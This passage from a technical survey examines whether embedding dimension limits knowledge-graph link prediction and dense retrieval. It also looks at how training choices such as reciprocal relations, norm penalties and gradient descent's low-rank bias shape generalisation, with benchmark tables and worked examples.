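Researchers usually train with 200 to 1,000 coordinates. A dimension of 1,185 is sufficient for FB15k-237, but the true sign rank may be much lower, so a model with 1,000 coordinates is not necessarily too small. The figures are more useful for comparing graphs. They suggest that FB15k-237 is close to what current models can fit and that the three biomedical graphs are harder, because some of their queries have very many answers.

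The construction also needs a freely chosen query vector for every pair of a head and a relation. A large enough neural encoder can supply these vectors, but bilinear models must build them from one vector per head and one set of weights per relation. For RESCAL and ComplEx, the smallest dimension known to be sufficient is up to 2|R| times the sign rank, or 474 times for the 237 relations of FB15k-237. DistMult cannot fit some graphs at any dimension because its scores are symmetric in head and tail.

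### Mixing several softmaxes

Increasing d requires more numbers for every entity. Badreddine and colleagues instead change the last step of the model. Many embedding models turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The logarithms of these probabilities are the original scores minus a constant for each query, so the table of logarithms has rank at most d + 1. The new layer, a mixture of softmaxes, computes K query vectors for each query, applies a softmax to the scores from each and takes a weighted average of the K sets of probabilities.

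The averaging has to come after the softmax. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which proposed the layer for language models, points out that averaging the query vectors first gives another query vector, with the same limit on the rank.

A mixture makes many more rankings possible, but not all of them, as the three candidates with one number each show. With q = 1, the softmax gives Ann, Bea and Dan probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96. With q = −1, it gives 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The average is 0.41, 0.11 and 0.48, so the order is now Dan, Ann, Bea, which no single q could produce. Bea still cannot come first. For any q, the probability is a convex function of the candidate's number, and an average of convex functions is also convex, so the largest value falls on Ann or Dan, who have the lowest and highest numbers.

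In the experiments, each of the K query vectors came from its own two-layer network. All K softmaxes used the same candidate vectors, so with K = 4 the layer added only 8 million parameters to DistMult's 94 million on ogbl-biokg. Training on openbiolink took about twice as long. On FB15k-237, with d = 1,000, the table of log-probabilities had rank 1,001 for K = 1 and the maximum rank, 14,541, for K = 4.

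The next table gives the test MRR at d = 1,000, first without the mixture and then with four softmaxes. ComplEx has 500 complex coordinates, which count as 1,000 real ones, and ConvE uses a neural encoder. The scores on ogbl-biokg are high partly because each test answer is ranked against only 500 candidates.

| Model | FB15k-237 | Hetionet | ogbl-biokg | openbiolink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | .331 → .311 | .288 → .312 | .801 → .837 | .316 → .347 |
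| ComplEx | .317 → .314 | .292 → .303 | .806 → .836 | .322 → .345 |
| RESCAL | .307 → .325 | .243 → .300 | .799 → .824 | .328 → .328 |
| ConvE | .301 → .316 | .262 → .313 | .807 → .817 | .308 → .336 |

On the three larger graphs, the mixture raised the average MRR by 0.02 to 0.035. On FB15k-237 the average hardly moved, and DistMult, the best model without the mixture, got worse. Badreddine and colleagues think overfitting is probably the cause. There was little reason to expect a gain on FB15k-237, since the best model with 200 coordinates already did nearly as well there as the best with 1,000. If a model can already fit its training facts, extra capacity only gives it more ways to fill in the missing ones.

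It is less clear how much of the gain on the larger graphs comes from removing the rank limit. With K = 1 there is only one softmax, so the limit remains, but the query vector still passes through the additional network. That change alone raised DistMult's MRR on ogbl-biokg from .801 to .821. Going from one softmax to four added another .016, so less than half of the improvement came from the mixing. The rank limit also does not easily explain how the gains vary with dimension. The limit is five times tighter at d = 200 than at d = 1,000, yet at d = 200 the mixture left the average MRR on ogbl-biokg unchanged and helped less on the other two graphs. Badreddine and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimension itself remains important.

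Work on language models suggests similar caution. *onóna* (2026) constructs a one-coordinate mixture that reaches rank 3, where a single softmax allows only 2, but adds that such an example does not show whether rank explains the gains of trained models.

Test scores alone cannot show whether a model underfits. An underfitting model does badly on both its training facts and the test facts, whereas an overfitting model does badly only on the test facts. Researchers have compared training and test scores in document retrieval, where a similar dispute about dimension began in 2025.

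### One vector per document

A retrieval system has to return the right set of documents for each query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many coordinates it needs if any set of k documents out of n might be the right one. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. The theorem says that

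d ≥ ln(number of sets of k documents) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

The proof compares volumes. If two queries have different answer sets, at least two documents each belong to only one of the sets, and the required gap in scores means the query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, that ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

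With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a million documents require at least 12 coordinates for k = 2, 52 for k = 10 and 425 for k = 100. However, no vectors can achieve γ = 0.1 for k = 100. In a later version of *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026), Wang, Yin and colleagues show that with many documents the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any dimension. For k = 100 that limit is 0.1, while γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. At the largest possible gap, the theorem requires about 335 coordinates.

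Weller and colleagues tested how many coordinates numerical optimisation needs by training the document and query vectors directly on the correct answers, without any text. They added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. For 100 documents, they needed more than 18 coordinates, while the theorem requires 4. A curve fitted to their results suggests that 1,024 coordinates would handle all pairs from about four million documents, and 4,096 would handle all pairs from about 250 million.

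They then built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists the things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two correct documents. These all come from the same group of 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, and the queries use 1,000 of those pairs. Recall@k is the share of the correct documents that a system returns among its first k. Leading embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates had a recall@100 below 20%. When the search was limited to the 46 documents, the best of these models still found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its first two results. BM25, an old method that matches words, was close to perfect on the full test, though its score fell by 89% on a small version that replaced words in the documents with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when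 given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together.

Weller and colleagues' own search found 12-dimensional vectors that solve the 46-document version of their retrieval test, so models with thousands of dimensions had more than enough to fit it. They nevertheless concluded that a single vector per document is fundamentally limited by its dimension. Scores did rise with the dimension, and training on similar queries about other things raised recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8%, which they took as evidence that unfamiliar material was not the problem.

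Several replies in 2026 made this point. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) noted that the 2k + 1 bound applies here too, so five coordinates are enough for LIMIT, which has two correct documents per query. Training was also more successful in this study. After a random split of the LIMIT queries into training and test queries, further training raised recall@10 from about 1% to about 40%. The same models then lost more than 40% of their recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches. Models that store one vector for each word or part of a word reached 98% on LIMIT and lost almost none of their MS MARCO recall. Wang, Yin and colleagues proved that 2k coordinates are enough for dot products, however many documents there are, and attributed the poor results to the difficulty of learning the vectors.

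The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which kept the document vectors of two existing models fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each test query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved more than 95% of the correct documents, even with the smaller model's 768 coordinates. The exception was a Covid collection in which a typical query has 529 correct documents, and the theory suggests that retrieval is harder when this number, k, is large. When a trained encoder had to compute the query vector from the text, recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%.

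Wikum and colleagues also compared training queries with new ones. For each query, they counted as many results as there are correct documents. BRIGHT is a set of difficult questions that need reasoning, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B is a large embedding model.

| Model and test | Recall on training queries | Recall on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, BRIGHT | 0.982 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, LIMIT | 1.000 | 0.068 |
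| One vector per word or word part, LIMIT | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A model that fits its training queries perfectly is not underfitting, so the failure on LIMIT is mostly a failure to generalise. A model that can match words in the query with words in the document avoids it.

Dimension may still matter in other applications. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to too few coordinates. With shortened vectors, recall on the easiest tenth of queries stopped improving at 32 coordinates, while the hardest tenth needed 256. However, this test shows how many coordinates the trained model uses, which may be more than the task requires.

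### Vectors that exist but are hard to find

The sufficient dimensions in this debate, like those for knowledge graphs, come from constructions that no one expects training to reproduce. With 1,185 coordinates, the polynomial construction for FB15k-237 sets the final entry of the last entity's vector to 14,541 to the power of 1,184. That number has more than 4,900 digits, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number can represent values of up to about 308 digits. Squeezing the entities into a smaller interval makes the numbers manageable but brings the scores of right and wrong answers extremely close together. Badreddine and colleagues note that such solutions usually occupy a very small part of the parameter space, which makes them hard to reach by gradient descent.

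Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated that the construction with 2k + 1 coordinates guarantees a margin γ of about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for 50,000 documents and k = 2, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. They also proved that, for n documents, a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible, about 1/(2√k). To keep such a margin, the dimension therefore has to grow with the number of documents, but only slowly.

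A large margin also helps with new queries. If the document vectors let queries retrieve every set of k documents with margin γ, they also let queries retrieve every set of up to k + 2γk documents.

The training method affects how many coordinates a model appears to need. Bangachev and colleagues compared two loss functions for fitting all sets of k documents. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used to find their curve, scores the correct documents against all others in a softmax. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no prediction, and training with it produced correct vectors in much smaller dimensions. Weller and colleagues' curve therefore partly reflects their choice of loss.

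For some tasks, no efficient method can find a good embedding. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers data of the form "a is closer to b than to c". Placing the items at random satisfies half of these statements on average. The paper proves that, even when some embedding satisfies nearly all of them, finding one that does noticeably better than half is NP-hard, whatever dimension the method uses. The proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, the conjecture that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. This is no longer an unproved assumption, because OpenAI has since released a proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

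Wikum and colleagues constructed a retrieval task with a similar gap. Each query is a set of keywords, and each coordinate of the correct query vector depends on whether the number of keywords from a hidden group is odd or even. Adding or removing one keyword can change the answer completely. A small neural network can compute the correct vectors, and the document vectors allow perfect retrieval. But any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as gradient descent does under certain conditions, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. The task is artificial, and the obstacle applies only to methods that learn this way. A method that uses individual examples can find the hidden groups quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

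## What steers training towards a fit that generalises

If the embedding dimension is large enough, many settings of the vectors fit the training facts equally well but predict different values for the rest of the table. Which one training reaches depends on choices that researchers make, such as which facts share parameters, how large d is and what the loss function penalises. Some of these choices greatly change a model's test results without changing what the model can represent.

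### Two vectors for one entity

The clearest case is CP, which gives each entity a head vector and a tail vector that Trouillon and colleagues call "completely decorrelated". A training step on sister(Ann, Bea) changes Ann's head vector and Bea's tail vector, but the score of sister(Bea, Ann) depends on Bea's head vector and Ann's tail vector.

In ComplEx, both scores use the same numbers. Take a single complex coordinate, write the vector of sister as s + qi, and let z be Ann's number multiplied by Bea's with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. Then

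sister(Ann, Bea) = s × (real part of z) − q × (imaginary part of z)

sister(Bea, Ann) = s × (real part of z) + q × (imaginary part of z).

If other pairs of sisters appear in the training set in both directions, training pushes q towards 0. The two scores are then nearly equal, so raising one raises the other. For a relation such as parent, whose reversed facts are false, training makes s small and q large, so a high score in one direction means a low score in the other. What the model learns about a relation from other pairs therefore determines how one fact about Ann and Bea affects the score of its reverse. SimplE, which Kazemi and Poole designed to fix CP, creates a similar link through its inverse relations.

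Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018), in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, improved CP without changing its formula. They added a reciprocal relation r⁻¹ for every relation r, and a training fact r⁻¹(t, h) for every training fact r(h, t). To answer the query parent(?, Dan), the model ranks the tails of parent⁻¹(Dan, ?). A model trained on sister(Ann, Bea) now also trains on sister⁻¹(Bea, Ann), which changes Bea's head vector and Ann's tail vector. If sister and sister⁻¹ end up with similar vectors, because other pairs appear in both directions, then sister(Bea, Ann) gets a high score as well.

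Lacroix and colleagues trained CP and ComplEx with and without reciprocal relations on five benchmarks, including WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR, and YAGO3-10, a graph with about a million training facts.

| Test MRR | WN18 | FB15k | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CP with reciprocals | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| ComplEx | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
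| ComplEx with reciprocals | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Plain CP could already represent every labelling, so greater expressiveness does not explain the gains. Lacroix and colleagues wrote that they had no strong theoretical explanation for them, but the differences between datasets suggest a partial one. Many test facts in WN18 and FB15k are training facts in reverse, and plain CP learns almost nothing in that case. CP gained only 0.03 on FB15k-237, which leaves out the inverse relations. It gained 0.35 on WN18RR, which also leaves them out but keeps its symmetric relations, whose facts often appear in both directions. Reversed facts cannot explain all the gains, because CP gained 0.19 on YAGO3-10, which does not have the leak from training to test set. According to Badreddine and colleagues, reciprocal relations are the most general way to predict heads, since they also work for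 neural encoders that can only rank tails.

DistMult takes sharing to its limit by using the same vector for an entity as head and as tail, which makes every relation symmetric. Lacroix and colleagues explain why this barely lowers scores on some benchmarks. It matters only if the test set includes queries for both the heads and the tails of the same entity under a relation that is not symmetric. Such queries make up 4% of the FB15k test set and 60% of the WN18 test set, but even on WN18 the drop in score can be small. In a large tree where every node has ten children, DistMult can rank a node's children above its parent. It then answers all ten queries about the children correctly and ranks the parent eleventh, for an MRR of about 0.95 over the whole tree.

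### Fewer numbers than cells

A small dimension also makes facts depend on one another. For example, once CP with a single coordinate had fitted three other facts, it necessarily scored parent(Eva, Bea) as true. Balažević and colleagues expect real graphs to need far fewer coordinates than their theorem on TuckER allows for, because true facts follow some structure, "otherwise nothing unknown could be predicted". Compression and prediction both depend on this structure, so a random table has no short description, and seeing part of it gives no clue about the rest.

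*Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review of methods for recovering signals from few measurements, counts r(2n − r) free numbers in an n × n matrix of rank r. A 20 × 20 matrix of rank 2 has 400 entries but only 76 free numbers. If the matrix really has rank 2, far fewer than 400 well-chosen measurements can determine all of it.

TuckER compresses the relations as well as the entities. RESCAL gives each relation its own matrix, which Balažević and colleagues consider a cause of overfitting. TuckER's core tensor contains prototype matrices that all relations share, and each relation's vector contains the weights for mixing them. If entity vectors have 200 numbers and relation vectors have 30, RESCAL must learn 40,000 numbers for each relation. TuckER learns 30 shared matrices of 40,000 numbers from all the facts together, and only 30 more numbers for each relation. Fifty training facts about a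 relation are far too few to determine 40,000 numbers, but they can help estimate 30.

Limiting the dimension is one way to prevent memorisation, and adding a penalty to the loss function is another. On four of their five benchmarks, Lacroix and colleagues used CP with 4,000 coordinates, several times the usual number, and controlled overfitting with such a penalty.

### Penalties on long vectors

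The usual penalty adds the squares of all the numbers in the vectors to the loss, which favours simple tables. With a single relation, or in a recommendation problem, the scores form one matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its singular values are their strengths. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The smallest possible sum of squares for two factors that multiply to a given matrix is twice its nuclear norm. Penalising squares therefore has the same effect as penalising the nuclear norm, which shrinks the weak parts of the matrix towards zero, however many coordinates the model has.

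This does not carry over to knowledge graphs, where each score multiplies three numbers per coordinate instead of two. If a head, a relation and a tail each have a 2 in one coordinate, that coordinate contributes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to the score. They would also contribute 8 if they each had a 1 in eight coordinates. The table shows the penalty for both options when it is a third of the sum of squares and when it is a third of the sum of cubes.

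| | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate that contributes 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Eight coordinates that contribute 1 each | 8 | 8 |

Lacroix and colleagues proved that the penalty on squares does not correspond to any norm when there are three factors. They proposed a penalty on cubes, which corresponds to a nuclear 3-norm. With cubes, the penalty is proportional to the contribution, as it is for the nuclear norm of a matrix. They applied this penalty to the vectors in each training fact, so entities that occur often are penalised often.

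With reciprocal relations, replacing squares by cubes raised CP's MRR from 0.34 to 0.36 on FB15k-237, from 0.46 to 0.47 on WN18RR and from 0.54 to 0.57 on YAGO3-10, but made no difference on FB15k. These gains are much smaller than those from the reciprocal relations, and Lacroix and colleagues found that settings such as the batch size alone could change the MRR by as much as 0.1.

### Gradient descent and low rank

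Gradient descent can favour simple tables even without a penalty. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports experiments that fitted a matrix, written as a product of factors, to a limited number of measurements. The factors were as wide as the matrix, so they could produce any rank, and many matrices fitted the measurements perfectly. When the factors started close to zero, gradient descent still ended at matrices with a low nuclear norm.

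A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the target matrix has two separate parts, with strengths 4 and 1, and the model stores each part as a product u × v, with u and v both starting at 0.001. For the squared error, u changes at the rate (strength − uv) × v. While the product is tiny, u and v grow exponentially at a rate equal to the strength of their part. By time 2.5, the product for the strong part has reached 3.97, while the product for the weak part is still 0.00015. The weak part reaches half its final size only at about time 7. For much of the time between, the model's matrix has almost exactly rank one. If a rank-one matrix already fits the cells that the model has to match, the error is then close to zero, so training has little error left to reduce by adding a second part.

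*Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) calls such stretches low-rank intervals. It analyses when they persist despite errors in the target matrix, which matters because in practice nobody knows the target exactly.

The 2017 paper conjectured that, as the starting values and the step size approach zero, gradient descent finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit. Later work refuted this. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that the conjecture matched experiments with many observed cells, where the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank. With few observed cells, gradient descent seemed to tend towards matrices of lower rank, even when their nuclear norm was higher.

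*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a concrete counterexample. The model sees the six cells in bold. The other cells show two ways of completing the table, first the one with the smallest nuclear norm and then one of rank one:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 or 1 | 1 or 100 | **1** | **100** |
| 2 | 1 or 100 | 100 or 10,000 | **100** | 1 or 10,000 |
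| 3 | **1** | **100** | 100 or 1 | 1 or 100 |
| 4 | **100** | 1 or 10,000 | 1 or 100 | 100 or 10,000 |

The first completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. The second has a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent goes to the second from a tiny starting point. Both completions fit the same six cells, but they differ by a factor of up to 10,000 in the others.

The preference for low rank can even drive a prediction to infinity. In a 2 × 2 table with an unseen cell x in the top left corner, a 1 in each neighbouring cell and a 0 in the bottom right corner, the singular values are 1 and 1 at x = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.1 at x = 10. The table is already close to rank one at x = 10, and a larger x brings it closer still. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes a proof that, on some problems of this kind, gradient descent has a probability of one half or more of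 making every norm grow without limit while the rank falls towards its minimum. It concludes that minimising rank describes gradient descent's bias better than minimising a norm does.

Theorems about this bias hold only under narrow conditions. Many assume infinitely small steps, as does *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), which also notes that the bias comes from the combination of training method and model, not from the method alone. To conclude that gradient descent beats wide random fits, Alexander and colleagues needed a theorem that gradient descent succeeds. They could cite only one for steps of ordinary size from a random starting point, and it covers a product of two matrices. It requires the variance of the starting values to shrink with the width k at least as fast as k⁻¹³·⁵, which for k = 200 is about 10⁻³¹, up to a constant.

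That theorem also assumes the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise ties the positive results on low-rank recovery to assumptions of this kind. Random mixtures of all the cells usually have the property if there are enough of them, but measurements of individual cells do not. For example, a matrix with a 1 in one unseen cell and 0 everywhere else has rank one, but every measurement of it is zero. So the guarantee fails if even one cell is missing, and in link prediction most are. Embedding models also multiply three vectors instead of two, and researchers usually train them with other loss functions and adaptive variants of gradient descent. A preference for low rank is a plausible reason why embedding models generalise, but these theorems do not show that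 the models have this preference.

### Rules supplied by hand

A researcher who already knows a rule can build it into the model. In the earlier example of mothers and parents, BoxE could fit the training facts either with mother's boxes entirely inside parent's or with part of one outside. Rule injection removes the second option by keeping mother's boxes inside parent's throughout training.

Abboud and colleagues proved that BoxE can enforce any finite set of symmetry, inversion, hierarchy and intersection rules in this way. BoxE can also capture rules that forbid something, such as mutual exclusion, but these are harder to inject. This is because separating one pair of boxes in one coordinate is enough, and the researcher would have to choose the pair and the coordinate in advance.

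They tested the method on SportsNELL, a set of sports facts from the NELL knowledge base with a known set of rules. They trained BoxE on 90% of the facts, with and without the rules. The full test set contained the remaining facts and everything the rules imply. On this set, the rules raised Hits@10 from 0.780 to 0.997. This is not surprising, because many of the test facts follow from a training fact in one step, and a simple program could derive them without any vectors.

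Abboud and colleagues therefore ran a second test that left out the facts the rules can derive from the training set. The model with rules reached an MRR of 0.954 and a Hits@10 of 0.984, again much better than plain BoxE. Rules can help because they also apply to the model's own predictions. Suppose neither mother(Ann, Dan) nor parent(Ann, Dan) is in the training set, but other facts lead the model to place Ann and Dan inside the boxes of mother. Because those boxes lie inside the boxes of parent, the model then predicts parent(Ann, Dan) too.

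Abboud and colleagues warn that the same mechanism lets rules make a weak model worse, because each false prediction produces further false ones. Their experiment could not fully show this harm, because the test set contained every consequence of the rules, which made the rules correct by construction. In practice a rule may have exceptions, such as the film sequels with a different director.

### A dot product against a neural network

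Recommender systems allow a direct comparison of a flexible scoring function with a restricted one. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the dot product of the user and item vectors with a multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network that takes both vectors as input. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so one might expect it to do at least as well.

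*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiments that had made the network popular, using data from Pinterest and the film rating site MovieLens. For each user, the test ranked one held-out item against 100 random ones. The table gives Hits@10 for three methods. NeuMF combines the network with a weighted dot product. NeuMF and the plain dot product both use vectors with up to 192 coordinates.

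| | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.454 | 0.274 |
| NeuMF | 0.709 | 0.878 |
| Dot product | 0.729 | 0.890 |

The network on its own also did worse than the dot product on both datasets at every dimension. Its scores came from the original publication, which reported results from the training round that did best on the test set, an advantage the dot product did not have. Rendle and colleagues add that careful tuning might still improve the network.

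To find out why the network did worse, they tested how well it could learn a dot product. They drew random user and item vectors, computed their dot products, added noise, and trained the network to predict the results. They chose the noise level to make errors comparable to those in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. With 128 coordinates and 128,000 users, which gives about 11.5 million training examples, the network's error was still more than 0.02 above that of a true dot product. Netflix Prize entrants took about a year to reduce the error by less than half as much, from 0.8712 to 0.8616. The network came closer to the dot product with more data and wider layers, including on vectors it had never seen. It can represent the dot product, but it needs a great deal of data to learn what the simpler model has built in.

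Rendle and colleagues also point out changes that affect learning but not expressiveness. A model can add one number for each user and one for each item to the score, to represent generous users and popular films. Two extra coordinates in an ordinary dot product could represent the same thing, but many studies have found the added numbers useful. Multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight does not extend the model either, but it can disable the penalty on long vectors. If the penalty does not cover the weights, training can divide all user and item vectors by 10 and multiply the weights by 100, which keeps every score the same and cuts the penalty to a hundredth of its value.

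### When one example is enough to force a rule

An inductive bias can also be too strong. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that in several popular models, a single example of a pattern can force the model to apply that pattern to the entire graph.

The argument is shortest for TransE, where a fact holds exactly if the head plus the relation equals the tail. Suppose that r₁(x, y), r₂(y, z) and r₃(x, z) are all true. Then

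x + r₁ = y, y + r₂ = z and x + r₃ = z, so r₁ + r₂ = r₃.

The last equation no longer contains any entities. For any other entities with r₁(x′, y′) and r₂(y′, z′), we therefore get x′ + r₃ = x′ + r₁ + r₂ = z′, so r₃(x′, z′) must also be true. In RotatE, the angles add up in the same way. If just one pair of people admire each other, rotating twice by the angles of "admires" leads back to the start, so admiration becomes mutual for everyone.

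Kim and Kim give the derivation for PairRE, a model that multiplies the head by one relation vector, rᴴ, and the tail by another, rᵀ, and compares the results. The three facts require, in each coordinate,

x r₁ᴴ = y r₁ᵀ, y r₂ᴴ = z r₂ᵀ and x r₃ᴴ = z r₃ᵀ.

Multiplying the first two equations and cancelling y gives x r₁ᴴ r₂ᴴ = z r₁ᵀ r₂ᵀ. Combining this with the third gives

r₁ᵀ r₂ᵀ r₃ᴴ = r₁ᴴ r₂ᴴ r₃ᵀ,

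provided that x, y and z are not zero. Again only the relations remain, and the equation forces r₃ on every pair that r₁ and r₂ connect.

Real graphs contain many accidental patterns for which this would be harmful. Of the 5,873 composition patterns with at least one example in FB15k-237, 1,546 have exactly one and 65% have ten or fewer. In 74 cases, the writer of film A acted in film B, and in 13 of these the graph lists B as the prequel of A. By contrast, when a person was born in a place and the place lies in a country, the person has that nationality in 1,082 of 1,422 cases. Kim and Kim trained PairRE and found that the difference between the two sides of its equation clustered near zero for both kinds of pattern. This is suggestive, but each side is a product of three small numbers, so the difference would be small in any case.

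The derivation assumes that the model fits every fact exactly. Trained models do not, so in practice one example pushes the model towards the pattern but does not strictly force it.

Their own model, PogRE, gives each relation a full matrix. Suppose first that a fact holds if the relation's matrix turns the head into the tail. Following r₁ and then r₂ from x leads to L₂L₁x, and following r₃ leads to L₃x. In an example of the pattern, both routes end at the same entity, so Ex = 0, where E = L₂L₁ − L₃. If entities have two coordinates and the example has x = (1, 0), the first column of E must be zero but the second is free, so the two routes can still lead to different places from (0, 1). A second example with x = (0, 1) makes the second column zero too, and then the pattern holds for every entity.

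In general, each example whose x is linearly independent of the earlier ones removes one more direction in which the pattern can fail, so d such examples remove them all. PogRE also scales, rotates or shifts the entity vectors, depending on the dataset, which raises the number of examples needed to d + 1. In TransE, the corresponding difference r₁ + r₂ − r₃ is the same vector for all entities, so one example is enough to make it zero.

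Full matrices would be too large, since the 237 relations in FB15k-237 would take 533 million numbers at the 1,500 coordinates PogRE uses. PogRE instead builds each matrix from a triangular matrix shared by all relations and 20 reflections specific to the relation, which takes about 8 million numbers in total. It also limits how much the matrices can stretch a vector, so if the pattern holds for one entity, it holds approximately for entities with similar vectors.

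The guarantee applies to few patterns. It requires d + 1 independent examples, which is 1,501 on FB15k-237, and only 111 of the 5,873 composition patterns there have more than 1,000. Even the rule about birthplace and nationality has too few, with 1,082. Kim and Kim describe d + 1 as sufficient but not necessary. For most patterns, any generalisation in PogRE has to come from the similarity of vectors.

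To measure over-generalisation, they took two accidental patterns about films and collected every fact outside the training set that would follow if the patterns always held. They counted the facts listed in the graph as true and the rest as false. The models score each fact by a distance, with smaller distances for more plausible facts. The over-generalisation ratio is the average distance of the true facts divided by that of the false ones. A ratio near 1 means that the model barely distinguishes them, and a ratio near 0 means that it gives the true facts much smaller distances.

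| Model | Over-generalisation ratio |
|---|---|
| TransE | 0.927 |
| RotatE | 0.921 |
| PairRE | 0.917 |
| CompoundE | 0.910 |
| PogRE | 0.869 |

In TransE, the true facts were on average 7% closer than the false ones, and in PogRE they were 13% closer. PogRE does better, but its ratio of true to false distances is still much nearer to 1 than to 0. Some of the "false" facts may be true but missing from the graph. Over all patterns with at most ten examples in FB15k-237, the ratio was 0.851 for TransE, 0.744 for CompoundE and 0.707 for PogRE.

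CompoundE is PogRE without its matrices. Adding the matrices raised the MRR from 0.357 to 0.369 on FB15k-237, from 0.491 to 0.506 on WN18RR and from 0.477 to 0.556 on YAGO3-10. PogRE also did better than the older models on test queries where a pattern suggests a wrong answer.

The number of examples is an imperfect guide to whether a pattern is a real rule. Marriage is symmetric for every couple, but FB15k-237 contains only 342 examples of the pattern. On relations like this, where a pattern always holds but has few examples, CompoundE had an MRR of 0.166 and PogRE 0.150. RotatE generalises more readily, which helped on such relations in YAGO3-10, where its MRR was 0.377 against PogRE's 0.283. A pattern can also have many examples without being a real rule. YAGO3-10 contains 5,742 examples in which "is located in" holds in both directions, although a city is in a country and the country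 is not in the city. PogRE treats a pattern this common as nearly universal, and it also did slightly worse than CompoundE on relations of this kind, with 0.172 against 0.185.

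## Experiments on expressiveness, patterns and prediction

In experiments, a model's full expressiveness and the number of patterns it can capture are only loosely related to how well it predicts held-out facts. Researchers have tested this on small artificial relations, on the standard benchmarks and on benchmarks whose test facts follow from known rules. Training methods and the choice of false facts often make a bigger difference than either property.

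### Fifty entities and five families

In an early set of tests in 2017, Trouillon and colleagues generated random relations among 50 entities. Each relation was a 50 × 50 table with equal numbers of true and false cells, and was symmetric, antisymmetric, transitive or some combination of these. The models trained on 80% of the cells, so the training set contained the mirror cell for about 80% of the test cells. The mirror cell is enough to determine the answer if the relation is known to be symmetric or antisymmetric. The score was average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the test cells and about 0.5 for guessing on these tables.

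CP, RESCAL and ComplEx can each reproduce any table of this size with 50 coordinates, the largest number in the experiment. ComplEx and RESCAL learned both the symmetric and the antisymmetric relation, and ComplEx did better. CP learned neither, because it uses separate head and tail vectors, so what it learns from a cell doesn't help it predict the mirror cell. RESCAL got worse as its dimension grew. With 50 coordinates, its relation matrix alone has 2,500 numbers, more than the 2,000 training cells.

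TransE did well on the symmetric relation and poorly on the antisymmetric one, even though it can guarantee antisymmetry but not symmetry. In a graph with a single relation, the model can freely set the shift to zero, and the score then depends only on the distance between the two entities, which is symmetric.

The second result surprised Trouillon and colleagues, but a short calculation explains it. With Euclidean distance, one of the two distances they tried, TransE compares ‖a − b + r‖ for r(a, b) with ‖b − a + r‖ for r(b, a). The first is smaller exactly when r·a < r·b, so the model has to arrange all the entities in a single order. If the relation is "beats", and Ann beats Bea, Bea beats Dan and Dan beats Ann, no order fits the facts. In a random antisymmetric relation, a quarter of all groups of three entities form such a cycle. A model can therefore capture antisymmetry, in the sense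 that it can rule out facts that hold in both directions, and still be unable to fit some antisymmetric relations. When the antisymmetric relation was also transitive, and so had no cycles, TransE generalised perfectly with very few coordinates, as did almost all the other models.

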